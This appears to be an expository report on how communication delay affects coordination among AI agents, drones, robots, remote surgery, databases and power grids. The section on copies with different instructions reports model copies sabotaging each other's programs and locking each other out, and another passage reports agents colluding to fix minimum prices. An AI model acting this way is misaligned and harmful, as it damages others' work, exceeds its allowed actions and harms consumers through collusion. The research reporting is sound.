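Sending all the facts to one agent can work better than a discussion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each of the facts that would change their minds. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 percent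 of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Machines on different continents could send their facts to one site in a fraction of a second and let one agent decide.

Gao also tested what happens when an agent drops out partway through, as it would if its link failed. When the agent had explained its estimates and left without notice, the group succeeded in 41 of 48 runs, compared with 43 when no agent left. When it had sent only numbers, the group succeeded in 20. Explanations matter because they stay in the record after the agent leaves. Groups did worse when the agent announced its departure, succeeding in 32 runs after explanations and 14 after numbers alone. Each combination of model and problem ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

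### Thinking takes longer than sending

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many rounds of discussion language models need to agree on an answer in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 answered the same question, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers until they agreed. This took an average of 2 rounds for school mathematics and 4.1 for competition mathematics.

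The table multiplies the number of rounds by the time the models took per round. It assumes 0.3 seconds of network delay in each round, enough for a coordinator to send a message to another continent and receive the reply.

| Type of question | Rounds | Total network delay | Thinking, at the fastest model's pace | At the median pace | At the slowest model's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2.0 | 0.6 s | 2.6 s | 8.8 s | 30 s |
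| General knowledge | 2.3 | 0.7 s | 5.8 s | 13 s | 1.7 min |
| Competition mathematics | 4.1 | 1.2 s | 24 s | 2 min | 25 min |

If the group waits for its slowest member on competition problems, network delay takes up less than a thousandth of the total time. Even at the fastest model's pace on school mathematics, it takes up less than a fifth. In the number game, each round has one exchange of proposals and one of votes, so all 50 rounds would need only 15 seconds of signalling between continents.

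Waiting for every model to answer adds a long delay, because the slowest took between 11 and 64 times as long as the fastest. Leaving out one model doesn't solve this, because the slowest model isn't the same in every round. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 was last in half of the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42 percent.

Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean that stops waiting once enough agents agree. A leader collects the answers, sends them back to the group for revision, and accepts an answer only if it keeps enough support for a set number of consecutive rounds. This guards against early majorities that don't last. In one example, two agents answer 17 and one gives the correct answer, 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 finds its mistake, and the majority moves to 13. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as existing methods, with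 accuracy within 2.5 percent of theirs.

Aegean's guarantee that answers never get worse optimistically assumes that an agent reading several solutions will always produce one at least as good as the best of them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3 percent on competition problems by itself and 54 percent after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But DeepSeek-R1 had been right 70 percent of the time, so Llama must sometimes have read a correct solution and still given a wrong answer.

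Faster models shrink the gap between computing time and network delay, but even Celeris-1, the fastest model described earlier, would need about 0.65 seconds to produce a 100-token message. That is more than four times as long as the message would take to reach another continent. Network delay would be the larger part of the total only if models could process a message and produce a complete reply, including any reasoning, in less than about 0.15 seconds.

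### Leaving agreement to a database

Agents working on a large project have to agree constantly on who does what. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A lead agent had instructions to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove and no other guidance on how to organise itself.

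The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. If two agents try to claim the same task, a database can accept one claim and refuse the other, so the agents don't need to agree on who takes it. They submitted their proofs to a shared file store, where another program checked them, so they didn't need to agree on whether a proof was correct either.

Such a team could be spread over several continents with little loss of speed. Each request to a database on another continent takes about 0.3 seconds. An agent that made a request every 30 seconds would lose one percent of its time, or about 17 minutes over the project. By comparison, the team wrote about two billion tokens, or only 19 tokens per second for each agent.

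This arrangement is weak because every agent depends on one database, though a consensus protocol could keep copies of it in several places. During a network partition, agents cut off from the database can't safely claim new tasks. Computing resources can also become a limit well before the network does. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

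Stronger models still needed shared records. In an earlier project, which Anthropic published in September 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a platform with a shared map of the proof, which linked each theorem to the smaller ones it depended on and let agents look up which pieces were ready to work on. The agents also checked one another's statements before proving them.

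The team of 1,000 was about nine times as fast, but it also used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the speedup is not a fair measure of what extra agents add.

Some projects need less coordination because their parts are independent. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search for one family of enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. An agent examining one stretch of DNA doesn't have to wait for an agent examining another, so delay between them would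 matter only when they compare results.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". But Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that a biologist with similar unpublished findings suspects people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Software projects are harder to divide, because a change in one part can break another. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Teams of 80 agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively. They completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents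 completed most of their changes while sharing files. Putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Copies with different instructions

Copies of a model can also work against each other if they have different instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to shut down each other's programs and lock each other out. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of these conflicts ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or continued until the four-hour time limit.

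The newer models usually settled the conflict within two hours. That is far longer than any network delay, and until then the copies were visibly damaging each other's work.

Milder conflicts arise when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to share things like a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, giving each user a separate agent led to worse results than having one agent serve everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Group orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages.

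Copies that share one goal would avoid many of these conflicts, which would be a bigger problem for an alliance of AI systems from different companies, or for copies that had received conflicting orders before they began to cooperate.

### Choosing alike without messages

Agents that would all make the same choice anyway don't need to exchange messages. People can sometimes coordinate without communicating too. Two friends who lose each other in a foreign city might both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points.

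Copies of a language model sometimes make the same choice even when nobody asks them to. In an early version of the game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same time. The agents could give their branches, which are separate working versions of the code, almost any name, but 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

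If each agent independently had a 60 percent chance of picking the popular name, two agents would both pick it 36 percent of the time, and ten would all pick it only 0.6 percent of the time. A thousand agents would almost never be unanimous, but about 600 of them would pick the popular name. That could be enough for an action that needs many participants, but not for one that a single exception could ruin.

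This estimate is rough because it comes from one group of 30. The agents also weren't trying to match and would have been better off with different names. Agents that knew they had to match might do so more often, because they could look for the most obvious choice instead of the one they liked best. But Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run the same model.

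Agents can also coordinate by watching each other. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete to sell goods that cost each of them the same amount. Agents given a private channel had openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no direct channel, by reading the public listings. Blocking their messages would therefore not stop them from coordinating as long as they could see the market. Delay would still slow them, as it does with messages, because an agent can't match a price before it sees it.

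Making the same choice is harmful when agents need to divide something up. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a limited computer system all sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A thousand trucks whose software picks the same fuel depot would have a similar problem. Numbering the trucks in advance would solve it without any messages, because truck 7 would simply go to the seventh depot on the list.

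## Experiments with robots, drones and remote control under delay

Trucks can use a numbered list to go to separate depots without exchanging messages, but they still have to avoid hitting each other on the way. Engineers have tested how late information affects drone flocks, lines of cars, robot arms and machines in operating theatres. The same delay was harmless in some tests and caused collisions in others, depending on how much the situation changed before new information arrived.

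### Drone flocks

Each drone in a flock chooses its own movements using information about its neighbours. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, flew 30 four-rotor drones this way outdoors, with no leader or ground computer steering them. Each drone found its position by satellite, broadcast its position and velocity by radio 11 times a second, and sent its autopilot a new velocity 20 times a second.

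The drones flew at one height inside a square 200 to 260 m wide with imaginary walls. Drones that came too close to each other moved apart, and neighbours tried to match their velocities. The closer two drones were, the less their velocities could differ, because a drone needs time and space to brake.

Each broadcast contained only 46 bytes, so the 30 drones together sent about 120 kilobits a second. Even so, nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80 percent of the messages. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 m, but long gaps occurred beyond 50 m. A drone that missed a neighbour's messages treated the neighbour as still flying at its last reported velocity.

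The flock flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, without a collision. It needed a lot of room, with nearest neighbours 12 to 30 metres apart on average and the closest pair between about 5 and 15 metres apart. Vásárhelyi and colleagues consider this close spacing for drones whose position readings were wrong by 2 or 3 metres and whose radio contact could fail for about a second.

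Distance contributed almost nothing to these delays, since a radio signal crosses 100 m in a third of a microsecond. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes an earlier flock of ten drones with a typical delay of 0.4 seconds and occasional gaps of several seconds, because the computer on each drone sometimes gave other tasks priority. Those drones were within 100 m of each other, yet their messages took longer than messages between continents usually do.

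To test higher speeds, Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated flocks of 100 drones with a deliberately pessimistic delay of one second. At 32 m/s, they had to raise the radio range from 80 to 320 m and widen the arena from 250 m to 1 km. Even then, each run averaged 3.5 collisions, counted whenever drones came within 3 m of each other. The collisions disappeared when the delay was shorter than a second and the radio range was more than 240 m.

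Range matters so much because fast drones need a long distance to stop, even without a communication delay. In a rough calculation, a drone flying at 32 metres per second covers 32 m during a one-second delay, then needs another 102 m to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Two such drones flying straight at each other therefore need about 270 m. Without the delay they would still need 205 m, so removing it shortens the distance by less than a quarter. At 8 metres per second, they need 29 m with the delay and 13 m without it.

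*Self-organized UAV Traffic in Realistic Environment* (Virágh, Nagy and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of drone traffic in which communication delay was the most destabilising of the environmental conditions studied. *Distributed Flocking Control of Aerial Vehicles Based on a Markov Random Field* (2023) describes an experiment with five small indoor drones that responded to commands 0.2 to 0.4 seconds late. To compensate, the researchers made the control program predict more steps ahead, and the distances between the drones stayed within 3 cm of the intended value.

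Drones that can see each other don't need to exchange positions. In *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020), each drone detected the others with cameras and processed the images on board. The drones flew for a total of 30 minutes without colliding, sometimes in front of trees, cars and people. Using cameras this way removes the radio delay, but the drones must have a clear view of their neighbours.

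Some recent flocks depend more on a central computer. *GO-Flock* (2025) tested six real and three simulated drones in a simulated forest with gaps of 2.5 to 5 m between trees. A workstation on the ground did all the computing and received data from the real drones ten times a second. The test therefore provides little evidence that drones could fly through a forest this way after losing contact with the ground.

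### Lines of cars

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 people drove at about 30 km/h around a circular track 230 m long. Nothing blocked the road, but small differences in speed grew from car to car until some drivers had to stop.

Each car had about 10 m of track, including its own length, which left a gap of about 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h. Drivers typically take about a second to respond to a change in speed ahead. According to the simple convoy model described earlier, they would have needed a gap of at least two seconds to stop disturbances from growing.

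Automatic systems can have the same problem. In Californian tests published in 2014, Vicente Milanés, Steven Shladover and colleagues found that speed changes grew from one car to the next in a line of four using commercial cruise control that measured the distance to the car ahead. When the cars also exchanged data by radio, the changes no longer grew.

### Light shows

Drone light shows involve far more machines than any flock. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* lists 33,615 drones in the air at once over Dujiangyan, in Sichuan, China, on 20 May 2026, more than a thousand times the number in the flock of 30.

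The separate record for drone shows run from a single computer stood at 15,947 drones in October 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *15,947 Drones! Shenzhen drone show breaks Guinness World Record again* (2025). The company EHang Egret raised it to 22,580 in Hefei on 3 February 2026, as DroneXL (2026) reported.

Shows can grow this large because most of the coordination happens before take-off. Vásárhelyi and colleagues note that the largest shows of their time used drones that followed individually programmed paths or obeyed a central controller. In a typical show with programmed paths, software calculates a path for each drone and checks that no two drones will come too close. A show with 33,615 drones has about 565 million pairs to check, but the software can take hours to do this before take-off. Each drone then stores its own path and follows it using position and time from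 satellites.

During the flight, the ground station receives status reports and can order drones to land. It usually also broadcasts corrections that make the drones' satellite positioning more accurate. These corrections are the same for every drone, so one broadcast can serve the whole show. If the ground computer instead sent each of 22,580 drones 20 velocity commands a second, the rate used by the on-board computers in the flock, it would have to send about 450,000 commands a second.

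Delay hardly affects such a show. A late status report doesn't change any drone's path, and a clock error of a millisecond puts a drone flying at 10 metres per second only a centimetre out of place. Wind still pushes the drones off course, but each can correct its own position without data from the others.

The method's weakness is that the stored paths cover only what the designers expected. If one drone falls, the others need no information about it unless it falls onto their paths. But drones that only follow stored paths would fly into a crane put up that afternoon unless an operator stopped the show. A flock could fly around the crane if its drones could detect it.

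### Robots that keep moving while a model thinks

A robot that tidies a kitchen can't store its whole path in advance, because the dishes won't always be in the same place. Many new robots use vision-language-action models, which are large AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are often too slow to control a robot one movement at a time.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) report in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that a robot arm may need a new command every 20 milliseconds (ms), while one model with three billion parameters takes 46 ms just to process its input on a powerful graphics card. They also report that a speed-optimised version of another model, with seven billion parameters, takes at least 321 ms to answer.

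The usual solution is for the model to produce a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, each time it runs. Black and colleagues used π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that produces 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. Many robots carry out half of a chunk, stop, and wait for the next. With a delay of 290 ms, such a robot would stand still for more than a third of the time.

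The robot could keep moving if the model started on the next chunk early, but the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the robot is reaching for a cup behind a bottle. The old chunk takes the arm to the left of the bottle, and the new one to the right. If the robot switches chunks halfway, its arm jerks sideways. Averaging the two could send the arm straight into the bottle.

Black and colleagues solve this with a method called real-time chunking. If the delay is six movements long, the robot carries out six more movements of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method therefore fixes the first six movements of the new chunk to match them. The model then fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The old chunk guides the next few movements less and less, and the last ones depend only on the new camera images. The robot estimates the coming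 delay from the longest of its recent delays.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including folding shirts, putting dishes in a sink and lighting a candle with a match. The model ran on a separate computer on the local network, with a delay of about 120 ms. They added 100 or 200 ms to imitate a larger model or a distant data centre. Across 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time, the added delay did not slow the robot at all when it used real-time chunking. When it paused between chunks instead, it became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms so badly that the robot's safety stop shut it down.

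The advantage was especially clear in lighting the candle, the only task in which the robot couldn't try again after a mistake. Real-time chunking also did best in simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

The method works only if the delay is no longer than half a chunk, which is 500 ms for this model. Using a computer on another continent would add about 300 ms to the model's own 97 ms. The total of about 400 ms is within the limit but longer than the 320 ms that Black and colleagues tested. Over the slow route between New Zealand and South Africa, the total would be 490 ms, only 10 ms below the limit.

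Smooth movement also hides how slowly the robot reacts. With a 320 ms delay, the robot may not respond for 640 ms or more if someone moves the cup just after the camera takes a picture. It first has to finish the chunk based on the old picture and then wait for one based on a new picture. The slow reaction probably mattered little in the six real tasks because shirts and dishes stay where they are.

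Later work has refined the method for longer delays and other kinds of model. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes network time in the delay and predicts that the problem will grow as models get larger and robots need more commands per second. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), the model took about 170 ms to run, and the main experiments used a delay of 267 ms. The researchers kept the delay constant by making the robot wait whenever the model finished early. They say that real robots could instead adjust to a changing delay.

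*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) extends the approach to models that produce movements piece by piece, as language models write text. It warns that a steady supply of movements does not guarantee that the robot will succeed at its task. The robot may smoothly carry out a plan that no longer fits the situation.

In the system that Black and colleagues tested, the robot's own controller moved the joints to the positions that the large model chose. Some newer designs also split the model into a large part that plans at a low frequency and a small, fast part that produces the movements. This makes it easier to keep the fast part on the robot, where it should be according to the theory of layered control. The large part needs heavy computing hardware, which is hard to fit on a mobile robot.

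### Surgery from another continent

In remote surgery, a person closes the feedback loop. The surgeon watches video from inside the patient and moves handles, and a robot in the operating theatre copies the movements. The surgeon notices the total delay between moving a hand and seeing the result on the screen, which includes the time the robot and video equipment take.

The network often causes less than half of the total delay. In *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, Wang, Ai and colleagues had surgeons in Beijing operate on pigs in Sanya, 3,000 km away. The round trip over the network took 50 ms, but the total delay was about 170 ms. The surgeons completed all 108 operations, although lost data interrupted the system twice.

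Wang and colleagues then raised the total delay to 270 and 320 ms for six experienced surgeons. All six finished their tasks safely, including removing part of a kidney. At 320 ms, their average rating of the extra effort rose from 1.3 to 3.3 out of 20, and they felt more pressed for time. The researchers judged that safety was starting to suffer and did not test longer delays.

Reducing the data rate did less harm. The surgeons could still operate at 1 to 5 megabits per second and even stop bleeding from a torn vein or artery. At 0.7 megabits per second, the picture was too blurred for them to tell one tissue from another.

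Wang and colleagues suggest that a limit of 320 ms also sets a maximum distance for surgery. Their equipment added about 120 ms, which leaves 200 ms for the network. That would be enough to reach the far side of the Earth over a straight fibre, but only about 12,000 km at the speed of their own connection. Faster video equipment would extend the distance, since the equipment at the two ends of the Beijing line caused more than half of its delay.

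In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), 16 medical students practised cutting and stitching on a simulator with delays from zero to one second. Their errors and the time they needed rose faster and faster as the delay grew, though the effect was mild up to 200 ms. All the students judged delays of up to 300 ms safe, between two thirds and three quarters accepted 400 to 500 ms, and fewer than a fifth accepted 800 ms or more.

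A surgeon who moves quickly under delay overshoots the target, as the remotely steered boat did. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* describes how the hand then swings back and forth around the target, which makes the movement take longer. Surgeons can avoid this by making a small movement and waiting to see the result.

Prediction recovers part of the time lost to delay. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* tested people who used a remote-controlled robot to move small objects between pegs, with and without a predictive aid. The aid shortened the task by 4 percent at a delay of 300 ms and by 13.6 percent at 900 ms. The task still took 242 seconds with the aid at 900 ms, longer than the 202 seconds it took without the aid at 600 ms.

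*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq et al., 2025) reports that a surgeon in Shanghai used a robot to perform five operations on patients in Kuwait, about 7,000 km away. No patient had complications. The network round trip averaged 167 ms. Signals passed through a relay server, which made the round trip about 28,000 km long, and light in a fibre takes 140 ms to travel that far. If the robot and video equipment added as much delay as in the Beijing experiment, the total delay was about 290 ms.

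The best clinical evidence comes from shorter distances. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery on the prostate or kidney. The surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km from the remote patients. All 32 remote operations that took place succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. In the one failure, equipment crushed a cable before the operation.

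That trial shows remote surgery can work well, but it provides little evidence about long delays, because the average network round trips took only 20 to 48 ms. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) argue that claims for remote surgery go beyond the evidence. They consider delays under 200 ms ideal and 200 to 320 ms manageable with good equipment, but doubt that surgery is reliable above 320 ms.

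Brief interruptions can matter more than the average delay. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* reports a connection that usually had a short delay but paused for a few seconds every five minutes, perhaps when the dish switched satellites. An artery may keep bleeding while the surgeon waits, so remote operations have a second surgeon beside the patient. In the Kuwait operations, the local surgeon was to take over if the network failed or if the delay stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, but never had to. Switching control took less than five seconds. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes a series of operations with a delay of only 12 ms, in which the bedside surgeon took over once, after a local cable came loose.

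### How much time the tasks allowed

The table orders the tests roughly by how much the situation could change during the delay, starting with the least.

| Test | Delay | How fast the situation changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light show with 33,615 drones | unimportant after take-off | the drones' paths were fixed in advance | a record |
| Robot folding shirts and moving dishes | about 320 ms | objects stayed still unless the robot moved them | no loss of speed |
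| Surgery from Shanghai to Kuwait | 167 ms, plus equipment | the surgeon largely set the pace | no complications |
| Surgery on pigs | 320 ms in total | the surgeon set the pace, except during bleeding | success with more effort |
| 30 drones at up to 8 m/s | gaps of about 1 s | neighbours were 12 to 30 m apart and flew in similar directions | no collisions |
| 100 simulated drones at 32 m/s | 1 s | each drone flew 32 m during the delay | 3.5 collisions per run |
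| 22 cars on a circular track | about 1 s, the drivers' reaction time | each car was about 0.7 s behind the next | a traffic jam |

In most of the successful tests, the machines or their operators made the task easier by slowing down or spreading out. The surgeons made smaller movements, and the drones kept their distance and matched their neighbours' velocities. A machine controlled from another continent could work this way in a warehouse, where boxes stay still on their shelves, but it could not catch a falling box, which drops more than a metre in half a second.

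None of these tests included a person trying to make the machines fail. A person can pull a shirt out of a robot's reach in less than the 640 ms the robot may need to detect the movement. Robots that depend on a distant model would therefore probably perform worse against people who resist them than they did in the laboratory, while the performance of robots with fast onboard sensors and reflexes would decline much less.

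## Measurements from deployed networks: databases, power grids, updates and worms

Most of the robot experiments lasted only hours. Databases, power grids and security software run all year, some on millions of machines, and engineers have measured how quickly they reach agreement, pass on changes and break down. In two well-documented cases, computers all over the world did the same thing within minutes or hours without reaching any agreement.

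### Spanner's deliberate wait

Spanner is the Google database behind Gmail and YouTube. It keeps several copies of all its data in different places, and a change takes effect once a majority of the voting copies have accepted it through a consensus protocol called Paxos. Spanner also timestamps every change, and the timestamps must match the order in which the changes happened. This is difficult because thousands of machines issue timestamps, each from its own clock.

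Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* illustrates the problem with the example of a bank customer who has $50 in checking and $50 in savings. The customer deposits $200 into savings and then withdraws $150 from checking. If the server handling the withdrawal has a slow clock, the withdrawal may get an earlier timestamp than the deposit. A program that looks up the balances as of a time between the two timestamps would find a total of minus $50, and the bank would charge a penalty the customer doesn't owe.

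Spanner avoids this with clocks that give a range of possible times instead of a single one. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2013) describes time servers in every datacentre, equipped with satellite receivers or atomic clocks. Every other machine compared its clock with several time servers every 30 seconds. Between comparisons it allowed for a drift of up to 200 microseconds per second, so its possible error grew from about 1 ms to 7 ms and then dropped back. Only about 1 ms of the possible error came from the communication delay to the time servers.

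Suppose a server's clock shows that the true time is between 0 and 8 ms past noon. The server timestamps the change with the latest possible time, 8 ms past noon. It then waits about 8 ms, until the clock's whole range is later than the timestamp, before it lets anyone see the change. By then the true time is later than the timestamp. If another change starts afterwards on a second server, its timestamp is no earlier than the true time when it starts, so it is later than the first timestamp. The two servers don't have to exchange any messages to get the order right.

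In tests with a single copy of the data, this "commit wait" added about 4 ms to the 10 ms that a change otherwise took. It now adds almost nothing. By 2023, the possible clock error was below 1 ms at least 99 percent of the time (Judd, 2023, *Spanner under the hood*). A server also chooses the timestamp before it asks the other copies to vote, so the wait is usually over by the time the votes arrive.

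### How long a commit takes

A database commit, the step that makes a change final, takes a few milliseconds when all the voting copies are in one city. In a test of Spanner in Tokyo, the Japanese online marketplace Mercari measured median write times of 6.8 to 8.8 ms (*Benchmarking Databases for Global App*, 2025). About 99 percent of the writes took no more than 14 ms.

Distance makes commits slower. In 2013, Google's advertising system kept two copies of its data on the west coast of the United States and three on the east coast. Commits took 72 ms on average at a single site and 103 ms when they involved several sites.

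*Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for a similar database from Amazon, whose clocks are accurate to within microseconds. With data in Virginia and Ohio and a third voter in Oregon, 99 percent of commits finished within about 30 ms, compared with 7.4 ms when everything was in one region. A commit needs only two of the three votes, so a server in Virginia can finish with Ohio's vote without waiting 62 ms for a round trip to Oregon.

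Amazon's design also reduces the number of round trips. Some databases lock each record before changing it, which typically requires a round trip for every statement in a transaction. Aurora DSQL prepares all the changes locally and checks for conflicts once, at the end. For ten statements between Virginia and Oregon, this cuts the network delay from more than 0.6 seconds to about 0.06 seconds. But if someone else has changed the same records in the meantime, the transaction fails and has to start again.

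Google mostly avoids votes between continents in its Spanner database. Google Cloud's *Instance configurations* states that the voting regions are generally less than a thousand miles apart. Spanner's standard three-continent configurations have all their voters in the United States, and the copies in Belgium and Taiwan only receive the results. A program in Frankfurt can quickly read slightly old data from Belgium, but has to contact Iowa to change anything. Wayfair's *Quantifying Google Cloud Spanner's Geographic Latency* (2020) reports that when the retailer tested this arrangement from Frankfurt, delays were up to 15 times as long as with its existing database.

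Votes between continents are possible, though. *Tiga* (Geng, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested a design with copies in South Carolina, Finland and Brazil, with some requests coming from Hong Kong. Each request carries a timestamp slightly in the future, by which time it should have reached the necessary servers. The servers hold the request until then and process all requests in timestamp order, so they usually agree after one round trip. If a request arrives late, agreement takes up to two round trips.

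When the lead servers for different parts of the data were on different continents, Tiga's median commit time at full load was about 0.3 seconds. Six other methods took 0.44 to 1.11 seconds. Better clocks made little difference, because an error of 4.5 ms is small compared with delays of 60 to 150 ms between regions. Commits became much slower only when the researchers disrupted the clocks enough to raise the error to 63 ms.

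| Database | Location of the voting copies | Commit time |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner, 2025 | Tokyo | 7 to 9 ms, median |
| Aurora DSQL, 2026 | one US region | 7.4 ms, 99th percentile |
| Aurora DSQL, 2026 | Virginia, Ohio and Oregon | about 30 ms, 99th percentile |
| Spanner, 2013 | both US coasts | 72 to 103 ms, mean |
| Tiga, 2025 | South Carolina, Finland and Brazil | about 300 ms, median at full load |

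Failures cause much longer delays than distance does. Tiga needed 3.8 seconds to recover after the researchers shut down one lead server. When Corbett and colleagues shut down all of Spanner's lead servers without warning, the database almost stopped and took about ten seconds to recover. The remaining servers had to wait for the old leaders' ten-second terms to run out before replacing them.

In Spanner's current two-region version, the automatic switch to the surviving region can take up to 45 minutes, because Google first gathers evidence that the other region has failed entirely. Customers who order the switch themselves usually get it within a minute. Telling a failed region from a slow one can therefore take thousands of times as long as sending a message between continents.

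In everyday commercial use, Spanner can also make one change everywhere through a pre-set plan tied to a clock, without a vote among all the machines involved. In the 2013 tests, a commit took 15 ms with one participating group of machines, 56 ms with 100 groups and 122 ms with 200. A change to the structure of a whole database could involve millions of groups. For such changes, Spanner sets a future time and registers it with every group in advance. Work with an earlier timestamp continues under the old structure, and work with a later one waits for the new structure.

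These measurements show how fast machines can record a joint decision, but not how long AI systems would need to reach a good one, since a database only checks whether changes conflict. The machines were also in professional datacentres, with good connections and nobody trying to disconnect them.

### Why power grids protect themselves locally

A power grid keeps generators in step over thousands of kilometres without sending messages. In continental Europe, generators from Portugal to Poland run in step at a grid frequency of 50 cycles per second. If one gets slightly ahead, it delivers more power to the grid, and the extra load slows it down. The same connection spreads disturbances, so when a large power station in Spain goes offline, people in Poland can measure the effect within seconds.

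Some power grid faults leave no time to wait for instructions from a distant controller. If a tree falls on a power line, the current can rise to many times its normal level, and nearby generators can fall out of step within a few tenths of a second. A protective relay at the end of the line detects the fault by measuring current and voltage, then opens a switch to disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. A message to a control centre across the continent and back would use up much of that time, and the fault might also have damaged the communication link. Relays at the two ends of a line often exchange signals, but engineers normally install backup protection that works without those signals.

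Slower problems can be controlled from a distance. Groups of generators in different parts of a grid can swing against each other, with each swing lasting about one to ten seconds. Wide-area damping control measures these swings at distant points and adjusts the flow of power to oppose them, much as a hand slows a playground swing by pushing against its movement.

Corrections damp a swing less when they arrive late. In a simple model with weak corrections, a delay τ reduces the damping to cos(2πτ/T) times its value without delay, where T is the time one swing takes. If the delay reaches a quarter of T, the corrections no longer damp the swing, and with a slightly longer delay they make it grow.

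| Time for one swing | Damping left at 0.1 s delay | At 0.2 s | At 0.4 s | Damping stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 99% | 97% | 88% | 1.25 s |
| 2 s | 95% | 81% | 31% | 0.5 s |
| 1 s | 81% | 31% | none; the swing grows | 0.25 s |

These limits apply to a controller that does not use prediction to make up for the delay. American engineers have tested wide-area damping on the direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles, with a total delay of roughly a tenth of a second. By this calculation, that delay reduces damping only slightly for any swing that takes two seconds or more.

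### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 45 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) calls the blackout the most significant power system event in Europe in over two decades.

The first power plants disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. In the investigators' timeline, the large losses of generation began at 12:32:57. Protective devices cut the lines between Spain and France at 12:33:21, and three seconds later the Spanish and Portuguese systems had collapsed. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900.

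In its final report, ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, that led to fast increases in voltage and a cascade of disconnections. When the voltage gets too high, protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage. But some of the disconnected generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection could push it higher and trigger the next. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that rising voltage had never before been part of such a cascade in the continental European grid.

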